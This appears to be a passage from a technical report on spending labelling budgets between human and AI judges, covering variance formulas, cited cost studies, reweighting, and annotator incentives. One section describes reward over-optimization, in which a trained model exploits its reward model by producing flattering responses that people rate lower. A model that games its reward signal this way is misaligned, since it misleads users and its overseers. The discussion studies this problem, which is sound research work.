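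Developers who have already labelled a fixed set of suspicious comparisons can still use those labels in an estimate. Suppose people have labelled all 1,000 flagged comparisons and found 600 errors. That count is exact, so only the other 9,000 comparisons need a random sample. If 300 of those are labelled at random, each sampled comparison represents 30 of the 9,000. Finding 47 errors in the sample gives an estimated total of 600 + 47 × 30 = 2,010, close to the true 2,000. Without the random sample, the developer could not estimate the 1,400 errors that the signal missed.

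## Dividing a budget between human and AI labels

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many human and AI labels to buy. One human label can cost as much as hundreds of AI labels, but the developer needs some human labels to measure the AI labels' bias. The best division depends on the two prices and on how well the AI labels predict people's choices.

### The allocation rule

Suppose the developer estimates a win rate with PPI++ and a random human sample. Let N now count every comparison that the AI labels, including the n that people also label. The variance formula for win rates then becomes

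σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + σ²ρ²/N,

where σ² is the variance of a human label and ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. The first term comes from the part of people's choices that the AI labels do not predict, so only human labels reduce it. The second term comes from the part that the AI labels do predict.

If a human label costs cH and an AI label costs cA, one more dollar of human labels lowers the first term by about σ²(1 − ρ²)/(cH n²). One more dollar of AI labels lowers the second by about σ²ρ²/(cA N²). Whenever these amounts differ, moving money towards the larger one reduces the variance, so at the best division they are equal. This gives

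n/N = √[((1 − ρ²)/ρ²) × (cA/cH)].

Take illustrative prices of $2 for a human label and $0.01 for an AI label, with $2,000 to spend, ρ = 0.6 and σ² = 0.25. The ratio n/N is 1.33 × 0.071 = 0.094, so the developer should buy about 950 human labels and 10,070 AI labels. The variance is

0.16/950 + 0.09/10,070 = 0.000177,

compared with 0.00025 for 1,000 human labels alone. That is 29% less, and the standard error falls from 1.6 to 1.3 points. Equivalently, the developer could keep the original precision and spend about $1,420 instead of $2,000.

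Human labels still take 95% of the budget. They also account for 95% of the variance, because under the best division each kind of label's share of the spending equals its share of the variance. A developer can check a budget by comparing the two shares. If 90% of the variance comes from having few human labels but only half the money is spent on them, the project needs more human labels.

The division doesn't have to be exact. Buying 5,000 or 20,000 AI labels instead of 10,070, and spending the rest of the budget on human labels, still reduces the variance by 27%. A poor early estimate of ρ also does little harm. If ρ were really 0.4, the division chosen for 0.6 would be within 1% of the best.

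The saving depends much more on agreement. The table assumes that people are evenly split and that the AI's errors are balanced.

| Agreement rate | ρ | Human labels | AI labels | Reduction in variance | AI price above which human labels alone are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 970 | 5,990 | 11% | $0.09 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 950 | 10,070 | 29% | $0.22 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 914 | 17,230 | 57% | $0.50 |

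The last two columns follow from putting the best n and N back into the variance formula. Compared with spending everything on human labels, the variance is multiplied by

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(cA/cH))².

AI labels are worth buying only if this is below 1. At 80% agreement, they reduce variance by 29%. Doubling their price to $0.02, for example by showing every pair in both orders, lowers that reduction only to 26%, and even free AI labels would raise it only to 36%.

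The noise in an unbiased training gradient has the same form, where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI gradients, so the rule minimises that noise too. This does not guarantee the best final model.

### When AI labels alone are better

The same $2,000 would buy 200,000 AI labels if none of it went to human labels. An estimate from these labels would have a standard error of only 0.1 points, so almost all its error would be bias. The combined estimate has a typical error of 1.3 points, so AI labels alone are more accurate only if their bias is below about 1.3 points in either direction. In the earlier win-rate example, the bias was 7.5 points.

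This threshold falls as the budget grows, because more money reduces the error of the combined estimate but not the AI's bias. The threshold is 4.2 points with a budget of $200 and 0.4 points with $20,000. Relying on AI labels alone is therefore most reasonable for small, rough comparisons.

The developer cannot easily check whether the bias is small enough. If human and AI labels agree 80% of the time, measuring the bias to within 1.3 percentage points takes about 4,500 comparisons labelled by both, which would cost over $9,000. A developer who spends the whole budget on AI labels has to rely on earlier evidence from a very similar task.

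### What the labels cost

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, give late-2025 prices for human and AI labels. They had crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 label whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The crowdworkers, recruited through the site Prolific, earned £9 an hour. With fees, human labels for 5,000 comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or 0.1 cents per comment.

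The study collected 8,150 human judgements at an average of 5.1 cents each, less than the 8.3 cents above because several people labelled some of the comments. Each judgement took about 11 seconds, and the median comment was 14 words long. At the same hourly cost of about $16 including fees, $2 pays for seven and a half minutes, a more realistic time to read and compare two long responses. An AI label for such a pair also costs more than 0.1 cents, especially if the model reasons in writing first.

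AI judgements used to cost more than this, and some still do. In *JudgeLM* (2023), 100,000 GPT-4 judgements cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), a study of what AI judges need to see, dropped Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge because of its cost. If each AI label cost $0.20, variance in the worked example would fall by only 2%.

These prices leave out the work of preparing a task. Hakimi and colleagues first asked people one broad question about each comment, and the annotators agreed poorly (κ = 0.175). Agreement rose when the researchers instead asked whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. They then gave GPT-5.2 the same two questions. With 3,800 labels, all four language models they trained classified comments better using these labels than using labels from a single-question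 prompt. The human pilot therefore helped design the AI prompt, but the published comparison excludes design costs for both human and AI labels.

A fixed cost of this kind matters most in a small project. In the worked example, AI labels save about $580 of a $2,000 budget. If designing and testing the prompt costs more than that, the developer should buy only human labels. With a $20,000 budget, the break-even cost is about $5,800.

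Quality control also raises the price of human labels. If labels cost $2 each and a quarter of them fail the checks, each usable label costs $2.67. Hakimi and colleagues kept six of eight recruits after a qualification test, and had an expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of the comments.

For specialist tasks, access to experts can limit labelling more than money does. *EuroExec* (2026) had human experts judge language models' responses to European executives' decision tasks. The paper warns that adding newer models later may mean repeating the whole study, because the organisation loses access to the original experts. A price per label does not include the cost of repeating the study.

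### When the AI labeller is weaker than the model it judges

AI labels are most attractive for testing new models, which existing AI labellers are least able to judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider an AI labeller that marks each of a model's answers right or wrong to help estimate a score, such as the share of questions the model answers correctly. They prove that if the labeller's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, then ρ² is at most 0.5. However many AI labels the developer adds, they can then at most halve the number of human or other trusted labels needed to estimate the score with the same precision.

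For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the labeller grades 850 of the 1,000 answers accurately. In the best case, the labeller catches all 100 wrong answers, and its 150 mistakes are all right answers marked wrong. Then only 100 of the 250 answers it marks wrong, or 40%, really are wrong.

If a labeller is no more accurate than the model whose answers it checks, at most half of the answers it marks wrong are actually wrong. Marking every answer correct would give an accuracy equal to the model's score, and a labeller would exceed that score if more than half of the answers it marked wrong were actually wrong.

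For two-valued labels, ρ² is the product of two differences:

- the share of wrong answers among those marked wrong, minus the share among those marked right
- the rate at which the labeller marks wrong answers wrong, minus the rate at which it marks right answers wrong.

For a labeller that does better than chance, the first difference is at most 0.5 and the second is at most 1, so ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. In the example, ρ² is 0.40 × 0.83 = 0.33, which allows a gain of 1.5 times. If the labeller catches only 60 of the 100 wrong answers and still makes 150 mistakes, the gain falls to 1.2 times.

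The gain can be smaller still if the model can correctly answer every question that the labeller can. Suppose this is the case and the questions have yes-or-no answers. Then wherever the model is wrong, the labeller makes the same mistake and marks the answer correct. Dorner and colleagues show that the gain is at most 1.125 in this case.

Such a labeller can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose it is right on 70% of questions, model A is right on those and another 10%, and model B is right on those and another 20%. The labeller agrees with A 90% of the time and with B 80%, so it gives A, the weaker model, the higher score.

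The theorem rarely applies directly to a win rate near 50%, because a labeller that agrees with people less than half the time is useless. For such win rates, the limit is 1/(1 − ρ²), which exceeds 2 only when agreement is above about 85%, assuming balanced errors. The theorem applies to lopsided comparisons. For example, if people prefer one model 85% of the time, AI labels with 80% agreement can at most double the value of the human labels.

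A labeller that is more accurate than the model can exceed the limit. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, Dorner and colleagues' limit rises to 2/ε. For example, if the model is right 80% of the time and the labeller 95%, the labeller makes a quarter as many mistakes and the limit is 8. The actual gain is 3.5 if half of the labeller's mistakes are on the model's right answers and half on its wrong ones.

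Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, with models from 2024. The possible gain stayed below a factor of 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of fixed marks, the gain also slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 points less accurate. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's judgements never doubled the value of expert preferences, though they came close for some models.

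The limit should apply less often to newer AI labellers on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. For preferences, a more capable labeller helps only if it predicts people's choices better, and disagreement among people restricts how accurately any labeller can predict them.

The theorem covers only unbiased estimates from a random sample, so a method could do better by knowing the labeller's error rates in advance, accepting some bias or choosing what people label. Dorner and colleagues examined one such alternative by treating MMLU's 57 subjects separately. When GPT-4 judged stronger models, the possible gain stayed below a factor of 2 in every subject.

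### A 14-fold saving in ranking systems

The savings in *Causal Judge Evaluation* look surprisingly large compared with a limit of two. The paper ranked five systems on about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4.1 nano scored every response, and GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, supplied the reference scores. No people took part, so the results show how well a cheap model can replace an expensive one.

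Scoring every response with GPT-5 would have cost $55. The cheaper method used 250 GPT-5 scores to calibrate 25,000 scores from the smaller model and cost $4.05 in total, 14 times less. It put 99% of pairs of systems in the same order as the full set of GPT-5 scores. The average across all the sample sizes and shares of reference scores tested in the paper was 94%.

Much of the 14-fold saving comes from reusing one calibration for all five systems, and the saving for a single system is 8.8-fold. Both figures exclude the checks that the calibration holds for each system. The paper recommends 50–200 reference scores per system for these checks, and collecting 200 for each of the other four systems would reduce the 14-fold saving to about 9.5-fold.

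The calibration added little to the ranking. The smaller model's raw scores ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly on average, against 94.4% after calibration. One system was deliberately unhelpful, which made four of the ten pairs easy. Another pair was the same model with a different random seed, so the "correct" order reflected only chance differences between their responses. Calibration mattered much more for estimating each system's score. None of the 95% confidence intervals based on raw scores contained the true value, compared with about 95% of those from the best calibrated method.

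*Causal Judge Evaluation* also gives a square-root law for dividing a budget, and the same check of comparing shares of variance with shares of spending. By this check, a 5% share of reference scores is too small for estimating a single system's score. With 1,000 prompts, uncertainty about the calibration caused about 90% of the variance, while the reference scores accounted for only 44% of the spending. If that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the number of reference scores, the best share is about 17%, which would reduce variance by about 25% for the same budget. The 5% share may still be enough for ranking systems, which needs less precision when their scores are far apart.

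### Training classifiers on AI labels

Hakimi and colleagues compared AI and human labels by training four small language models to recognise hostile comments, using either 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 or 3,800 from crowdworkers. They report that the AI labels cost about $29 and the human labels about $316. They scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the hostile and non-hostile classes equal weight.

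| Model trained | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 AI labels | 24,774 AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

The larger set of AI labels gave better results than the human labels for three of the four models. With equal numbers of labels, the two sources gave nearly equal results for every model except ModernGBERT, so the larger set did better mainly because of its size.

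The tenfold difference in cost depends on how the costs are counted. The $316 figure assumes that every comment cost the same, but the 3,800 training comments had one human label each and the test comments had at least three. At 5.1 cents per judgement, the training labels cost about $194. Both approaches also need the human-labelled test set, which cost about $222, and an AI filtering step, which cost $6. Including these, the total is about $256 with AI training labels and $422 with human ones, a 1.6-fold difference. The difference would approach tenfold only in a project that needed many more training labels for the same test set.

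The AI labels succeeded partly because the human labels were noisy. Crowdworkers often disagreed, and each human training label came from one person. Consistent AI labels can be as useful as such noisy labels, even if they contain some systematic errors. The same may be true for preferences.

Systematic errors may do more harm in preference training than in the classification task. GPT-5.2 called comments about border control hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, but this hardly affected the overall score because few comments were about that topic. A language model trained on preferences can amplify such errors, as in the earlier example of length bias. The classification task also had a written definition that both people and the AI followed, while people who choose the better of two responses may each use a different standard.

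The classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong, so low confidence is a less reliable sign of their mistakes. They gave the wrong label a probability above 0.90 in 11–30% of their errors, compared with 2–14% for the classifiers trained on human labels.

### Dividing money between kinds of human judgement

Human judgements also differ in price. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a case where two AI models each predict an item's score for free. The developer can pay a person to find the true score, or pay less for a quick judgement of which prediction is closer.

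Some true scores are essential, because quick judgements of which prediction is closer don't show how far off the predictions are on average, no matter how many are collected. For example, if the AI models predict 3 and 5 and a person says that 3 is closer, the true score is below 4, but it could be 1 or 3.5.

Quick judgements can still make the true scores go further. The reasoning behind the allocation rule gives a simple condition for items chosen at random. Let D be the share of the variation in true scores that the quick judgements explain beyond the AI predictions, and let R be the share that remains unexplained. If a true score costs r times as much as a quick judgement, buying some quick judgements on their own is worthwhile when

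D/R > 1/(r − 1).

Suppose the AI predictions explain 36% of the variation in true scores and quick judgements explain another 10%, leaving 54% unexplained. In that case, quick judgements are worth buying if a true score costs more than 6.4 times as much as a quick judgement. The method by Dong and colleagues starts from a small labelled sample and estimates which kind of judgement is most useful for each item.

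The paper applies the method to the politeness of online requests and reports better precision than simpler ways of spending the same budget. However, it derives the quick judgements from existing human scores, so they always agree with the true score. People making quick judgements would sometimes be wrong, which would lower D and make those judgements less useful.

A developer collecting preference labels has a similar choice between quick crowd judgements and slower judgements by people who check facts or run code. The condition applies if the slower judgement is the target and the quick one helps predict it.

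### Why headline savings differ

Published savings are hard to compare because each study holds a different result fixed and uses a different baseline.

| Source | Result held fixed | Baseline | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation example at 80% agreement | Variance of a win rate | 1,000 human labels | 29% of the cost |
| Dorner and colleagues | Variance of a model's score | Trusted labels alone | At most half of those labels, if the labeller is no more accurate than the model |
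| *Causal Judge Evaluation* | Order of five systems, almost exactly | GPT-5 scores for every response | 14-fold |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Classifier quality, equal or better in three of four cases | 3,800 human labels | About 10-fold, for training labels only |

Savings are largest when the goal is to rank systems accurately, because ranking two systems often takes very few labels. If people prefer model A 60% of the time, a random sample of 100 human labels puts A ahead about 97% of the time. Having people label 100 comparisons instead of 10,000 saves 99% of the cost without any AI labels. The saving due to the AI is therefore measured against the smallest human-only sample that would rank the systems equally well, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* does not report that comparison.

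When a study measures label accuracy, the amount of human labeling saved depends on the accuracy required. In the earlier example of error repair, 1,000 human checks raised the share of correct labels from 80% to 86%. A developer who accepts 86% saves nine tenths of the human labels, but if every label must be correct, people may have to check them all, because any unchecked label could be wrong.

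Developers care most about final model quality, but it can be a poor measure of savings because adding labels may barely change it. With RLTHF and DeDPO, models trained on a fraction of the human labels often did about as well as models trained on all of them. In one DeDPO test, however, training on the smaller set of human labels alone worked just as well, so the saving there did not depend on AI labels.

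## When the human sample no longer represents the task

Every correction described so far assumes that the human-labelled comparisons resemble the ones being corrected, and that the labels express the preferences the developer wants. Training undermines the first assumption because it changes the responses the model writes. The second assumption fails when annotators stop checking their work or the developer asks the wrong people.

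### Reweighting old comparisons

Suppose a developer uses an AI labeller to compare a model with a fixed baseline. The labeller overstates the model's win rate by 2 points when its response is short and by 20 points when it is long. Before training, 20% of the model's responses are long, so a human sample gives an average bias of

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 points.

After training, 60% of responses are long, so the bias is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.8 points. Subtracting the old figure of 5.6 points would leave 7.2 points of bias.

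Density-ratio weighting can correct this without new labels. It multiplies each old comparison by the probability that the current model would write the response, divided by the probability that the old model would. Long responses get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and short ones a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted average is

0.8 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 × 20 = 12.8,

which is correct. If the model wrote both responses in a comparison, the weight is the product of two ratios:

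w = [π(y₁)/π_old(y₁)] × [π(y₂)/π_old(y₂)].

DDPO and DIPO both use ratios of this kind.

As the DIPO example showed, small changes in token probabilities multiply into large ratios. If the current model makes each of 200 tokens 2% more likely, the ratio is 1.02²⁰⁰ ≈ 52 for one response and about 2,750 for a pair of such responses. In a sample of 500 comparisons, one such pair can outweigh all the others combined.

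The loss of precision depends on how far the model has moved. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, and the KL divergence from the old model is k for each response, then n old pairs are worth roughly n × e^(−4k) fresh ones. For example, 500 old pairs are worth about 184 fresh ones at k = 0.25 and about nine at k = 1.

Clipping limits the damage by capping the weights. With a cap of 2 in the example, the estimated bias is 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 × 20 = 8.8 points, which is 4 points too low. The cap brings back bias because it lowers the weight of the responses that training has made more common. Flattening, a gentler alternative, raises every weight to a power η between 0 and 1. The correction ranges from none at η = 0 to complete at η = 1.

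Reweighting the old sample cannot reveal errors on responses missing from it. If the old model wrote a certain kind of response once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 500 pairs has only a 1% chance of containing one.

### A test on language models

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied weighting to the reward model. They began with about 278,000 pairs of responses from a starting model. They used a larger reward model instead of people to label these pairs and to judge the final responses.

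After every 100,000 training samples, the researchers retrained the reward model on the same labels with new weights. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the current model instead of the starting one. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

| Task and model | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
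| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The top row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2–3 points, and the other rows come from single runs. The method also did better than standard training when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results (70.4% against 57.0%).

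The weights probably contributed little to the improvement, because the researchers made them nearly equal. They first replaced each weight w with w/(0.9 + 0.1w), which cannot exceed 10, and then raised the result to the power 0.001. The final weights therefore could not exceed 10^0.001 ≈ 1.002, even for a pair that should have had a weight of 2,750.

An ablation supports this reading. In a single run on summaries, standard training scored 59.6% and the full method scored 68.6% after two rounds. Changing the reference for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The 1.1-point difference between this and the full method is smaller than the usual variation between runs. Ackermann and colleagues used unflattened weights only in a toy problem where each action was a pair of numbers, and there the method came close to the best possible result.

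Their theory shows why the weights needed flattening. The bound on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. With a largest weight of 2,750, matching the bound for a largest weight of 1 would take 2,750², or about 7.6 million, times as many comparisons.

### How training finds the labeller's errors

In reward over-optimization, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people would perceive levels off or falls, because training favours responses that the reward model overrates.

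Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses flatter the user. People score these one point below ordinary responses, but the reward model scores them one point above. The table uses the exact solution from the first section.

| Strength of the KL penalty, β | Share of flattering responses | Average reward-model score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
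| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The reward model's average error is 0.02 points before training and 1.99 points after training at β = 0.1. An audit of 100 responses from the starting model would have a 37% chance of containing no flattery. Even if the error were measured exactly, subtracting 0.02 from every score would not change the outcome, because training depends only on differences between scores.

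An AI labeller's average bias on the starting model's responses is a poor predictor of the harm it will do in training. Its errors on the responses it scores highest matter more. The developer can look for these errors by training a model briefly, then asking people to judge that model's new responses.

### Collecting fresh labels during training

Fresh labels come from comparisons between the current model's responses, so they need no density ratios. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well fresh labels prevent over-optimization. They trained a small language model for four rounds, collecting labels for 1,000 prompts in each round from a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The KL penalty was very weak, which made over-optimization easy to produce.

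In the first round, the large reward model's average score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, training from the original starting model no longer produced this collapse. Density-ratio weighting would be useless at divergences that large because, by the earlier formula, the old pairs retain almost no information even at a KL of 50.

Reward models improved partly because the labels were newer, not only because there were more of them. Models trained on only the latest 1,000 prompts did much better than the first round's models, which were trained on the same number. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. But gains became small after about three rounds, and every method Wolf and colleagues used left some over-optimization.

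Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest model, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. New labels can correct the reward model's errors while the language model keeps the behavior it learned by exploiting them.

A much larger experiment suggests that fresh labels could also save money. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating the model and its reward model after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it performed as well as a model trained on 200,000 labels of the starting model's responses. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices and judged the results.

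Training on fresh responses accounts for only part of that tenfold saving, because the method also chose which pairs to label. It generated 16 responses to each prompt and collected a label for the pair on which the predictions of 100 small reward networks varied most. Online training with randomly chosen pairs still beat training on old responses, but by a smaller margin. Asghari and colleagues had to add a small positive constant to each training signal, because without it the model's performance eventually collapsed.

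The paper projects a 1,000-fold saving at one million labels, which relies on extending the older method's curve to one billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. The simulated annotator is also easier to learn from than real people because all its choices follow one fixed set of scores.

Updating after every 64 labels is awkward with real annotators because training has to wait for them each time, and collecting 20,000 labels takes about 310 rounds. A developer could instead let the AI labeller judge new responses continuously, and ask people to label a random sample after each larger block of training to keep the measured bias up to date.

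None of these experiments directly compares weighting with fresh labels. The calculations above support weighting only when the model has changed little, with a KL divergence well below 1 per response. For larger changes, a few hundred fresh labels are probably more useful than thousands of old ones.

### When annotators stop checking

Fresh labels help only if people judge the responses themselves. Many labelling tools show annotators an AI label and ask them to correct it. If the AI is usually right, accepting its label is quick and rarely has a downside for the annotator.

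Showing annotators the AI's labels can hide the bias that the human sample is supposed to measure. In the earlier win-rate example, the AI labeller disagreed with people on 22.5% of comparisons and had a bias of 7.5 points. If annotators see its labels and notice only 60% of its errors in each direction, the measured disagreement falls to 13.5% and the measured bias to 4.5 points. PPI would then leave 3 points of bias in the win rate, and the AI labeller would look more accurate than it is.

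Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model the annotator's decision. The AI is wrong with probability p. An annotator who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, notices an error with probability q(e), so the final label is correct with probability

1 − p × (1 − q(e)).

In their simplest case, q(e) = e and effort costs the annotator e²/2. If each correct label earns R and the AI is wrong with probability p, the annotator's best choice is e = R × p, up to a maximum of 1. The developer therefore has to pay more for the same effort as the AI improves. To induce an effort of 0.8, the developer must pay 4 per correct label when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and 80 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

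The researchers prove that this incentive collapse affects every payment rule based only on accuracy. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and annotators are indifferent to risk, the required payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate rules may slow this growth but cannot stop it. Ordinary test questions with known answers do not help, because the AI usually gets those right too.

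Their remedy is to show a deliberately wrong AI answer on a random share ρ of tasks and pay a bonus b for correcting it. In the simple case, effort becomes

e = ρ × b,

which does not depend on p. With ρ = 0.1 and b = 8, effort is 0.8 and the expected bonus is 0.1 × 8 × 0.8 = 0.64 per task. Real AI mistakes from the past can also serve as hidden tests and may be harder to recognise.

Yin and colleagues combined these tests with active sampling and simulated two studies, one of election attitudes and one of proteins. For confidence intervals of the same width, their method cut the budget by about 80% in the first and 70% in the second. However, they calculated the annotators' effort from the model instead of observing it. Their estimator also divides by q(e), which they assumed was known. If a developer in the win-rate example assumed a detection rate of 80% when it was really 60%, the corrected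 bias would be 4.5/0.8 = 5.6 points instead of 7.5.

Hidden tests are harder to design for preference labels because an answer can be wrong only when nearly everyone prefers the same response. Annotators may also notice errors more often on these clear comparisons than on close ones. For an audit sample, a simpler precaution is to hide the AI's label so that annotators aren't tempted to accept it, though they may still consult an AI model of their own.

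### Telling error from disagreement

With only one label per person, we can't tell real disagreement from annotator mistakes. Suppose 70% of the labels for a comparison favour the first response. Everyone might prefer that response after careful reading, with each annotator making a mistake 30% of the time, or 30% of people might really prefer the second response.

Asking the same people again can help distinguish mistakes from stable preferences. When labels split 70/30, two different people agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time in either case. One person's two answers also match 58% of the time if the minority labels are independent mistakes, but they always match if those labels reflect stable preferences. The second request should come late enough that annotators don't remember their first answer.

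Majority voting corrects mistakes well, but it also removes real disagreement. If 80% of people prefer a concise answer and 20% prefer detailed steps, a majority of nine random people favours the concise answer 98% of the time. A reward model trained on these majorities would predict that only 2% of people prefer detailed steps, instead of 20%.

Screening annotators can have the same effect before anyone counts the votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT project tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. If such a rule excluded everyone who prefers detailed steps, the measured preference for concise answers would rise from 80% to 100%. PPI would then correct the AI labels towards 100%, because it treats the human sample as the truth.

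Keeping the correct share of 80% is still not enough to serve the minority. In the first section's example, a model trained on an 80% preference with β = 0.1 produced the more popular response over 99.9% of the time. The developer needs either a model that can predict which kind of answer a user wants or separate reward models for the two groups. Both options require enough human labels from the minority to measure its preferences.

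### What a human label stands for

Whether disagreement counts as error depends on why the developer asked people. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to review. They may provide evidence about a fact or a community's views. They may also have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave.

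| Role of the label | Example | Who should label | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's judgement | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | People who can reproduce the developer's choices | Treat it as error |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of medication correct? | People with relevant knowledge | Usually treat it as error |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | A representative sample | Keep the shares |
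| Authority to decide | Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A random, representative group whose decision the developer accepts | Settle it by a fair rule |

These roles call for different human samples. If the target is the developer's own judgement, a few hundred labels from the developer are the right reference for correcting the AI. If the target is a community's views, both the comparisons and the people have to be random samples. Five hundred labels from ten annotators may cover the comparisons well but not the community. If 20% of people hold a minority view, a random group of ten has an 11% chance of including none of them.

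If people's choices have authority because of who made them, an AI model cannot replace those choices, even if it predicts every vote correctly. PPI is perhaps easier to defend than AI labels alone, because its expected result equals the human vote and the AI only reduces the random error. But the public would still have to accept an estimate instead of a count of the votes.

Coyne recommends separate labelling procedures for different qualities instead of a single question about which response is better. This makes each label's meaning clearer but divides the budget, because the developer has to measure the AI's errors separately for each quality. The developer also has to decide how much each quality should count, which Coyne leaves open.

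### When AI labels are the better evidence

For questions of fact, a hurried annotator may be a worse judge than the AI. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one sounds more confident. Careful experts would give the confident model a win rate of 50%, the AI labeller gives it 52%, and hurried annotators give it 56%. PPI would move the AI's estimate from 52% to 56%, further from the experts' 50%.

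Several 2025 and 2026 results described earlier make this plausible. The best AI judge was almost always right on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. In the Skywork project, human labels were much more useful when annotators had research tools. Classifiers that Hakimi and colleagues trained on AI labels did at least about as well as those trained on the same number of crowd labels.

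This is indirect evidence that AI labels can be more accurate than hurried human ones. To test this directly, researchers could have the AI and hurried annotators label the same comparisons, then check both sets of labels against careful judgements by experts who had seen neither set.

If the hurried labels are biased, spending the same money on fewer careful ones can reduce the error. Suppose 500 hurried labels have a bias of 6 points and a standard error of 2.2, for a typical error of √(6² + 2.2²) = 6.4 points. If a careful label costs four times as much, the developer can afford 125, with no bias and a standard error of 4.5 points. Adding AI labels with PPI++ could reduce that error further.

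For questions of taste, an annotator's quick choice isn't necessarily a mistake. Users often skim responses, so an annotator who also skims may predict their preferences better than an expert who studies every sentence.
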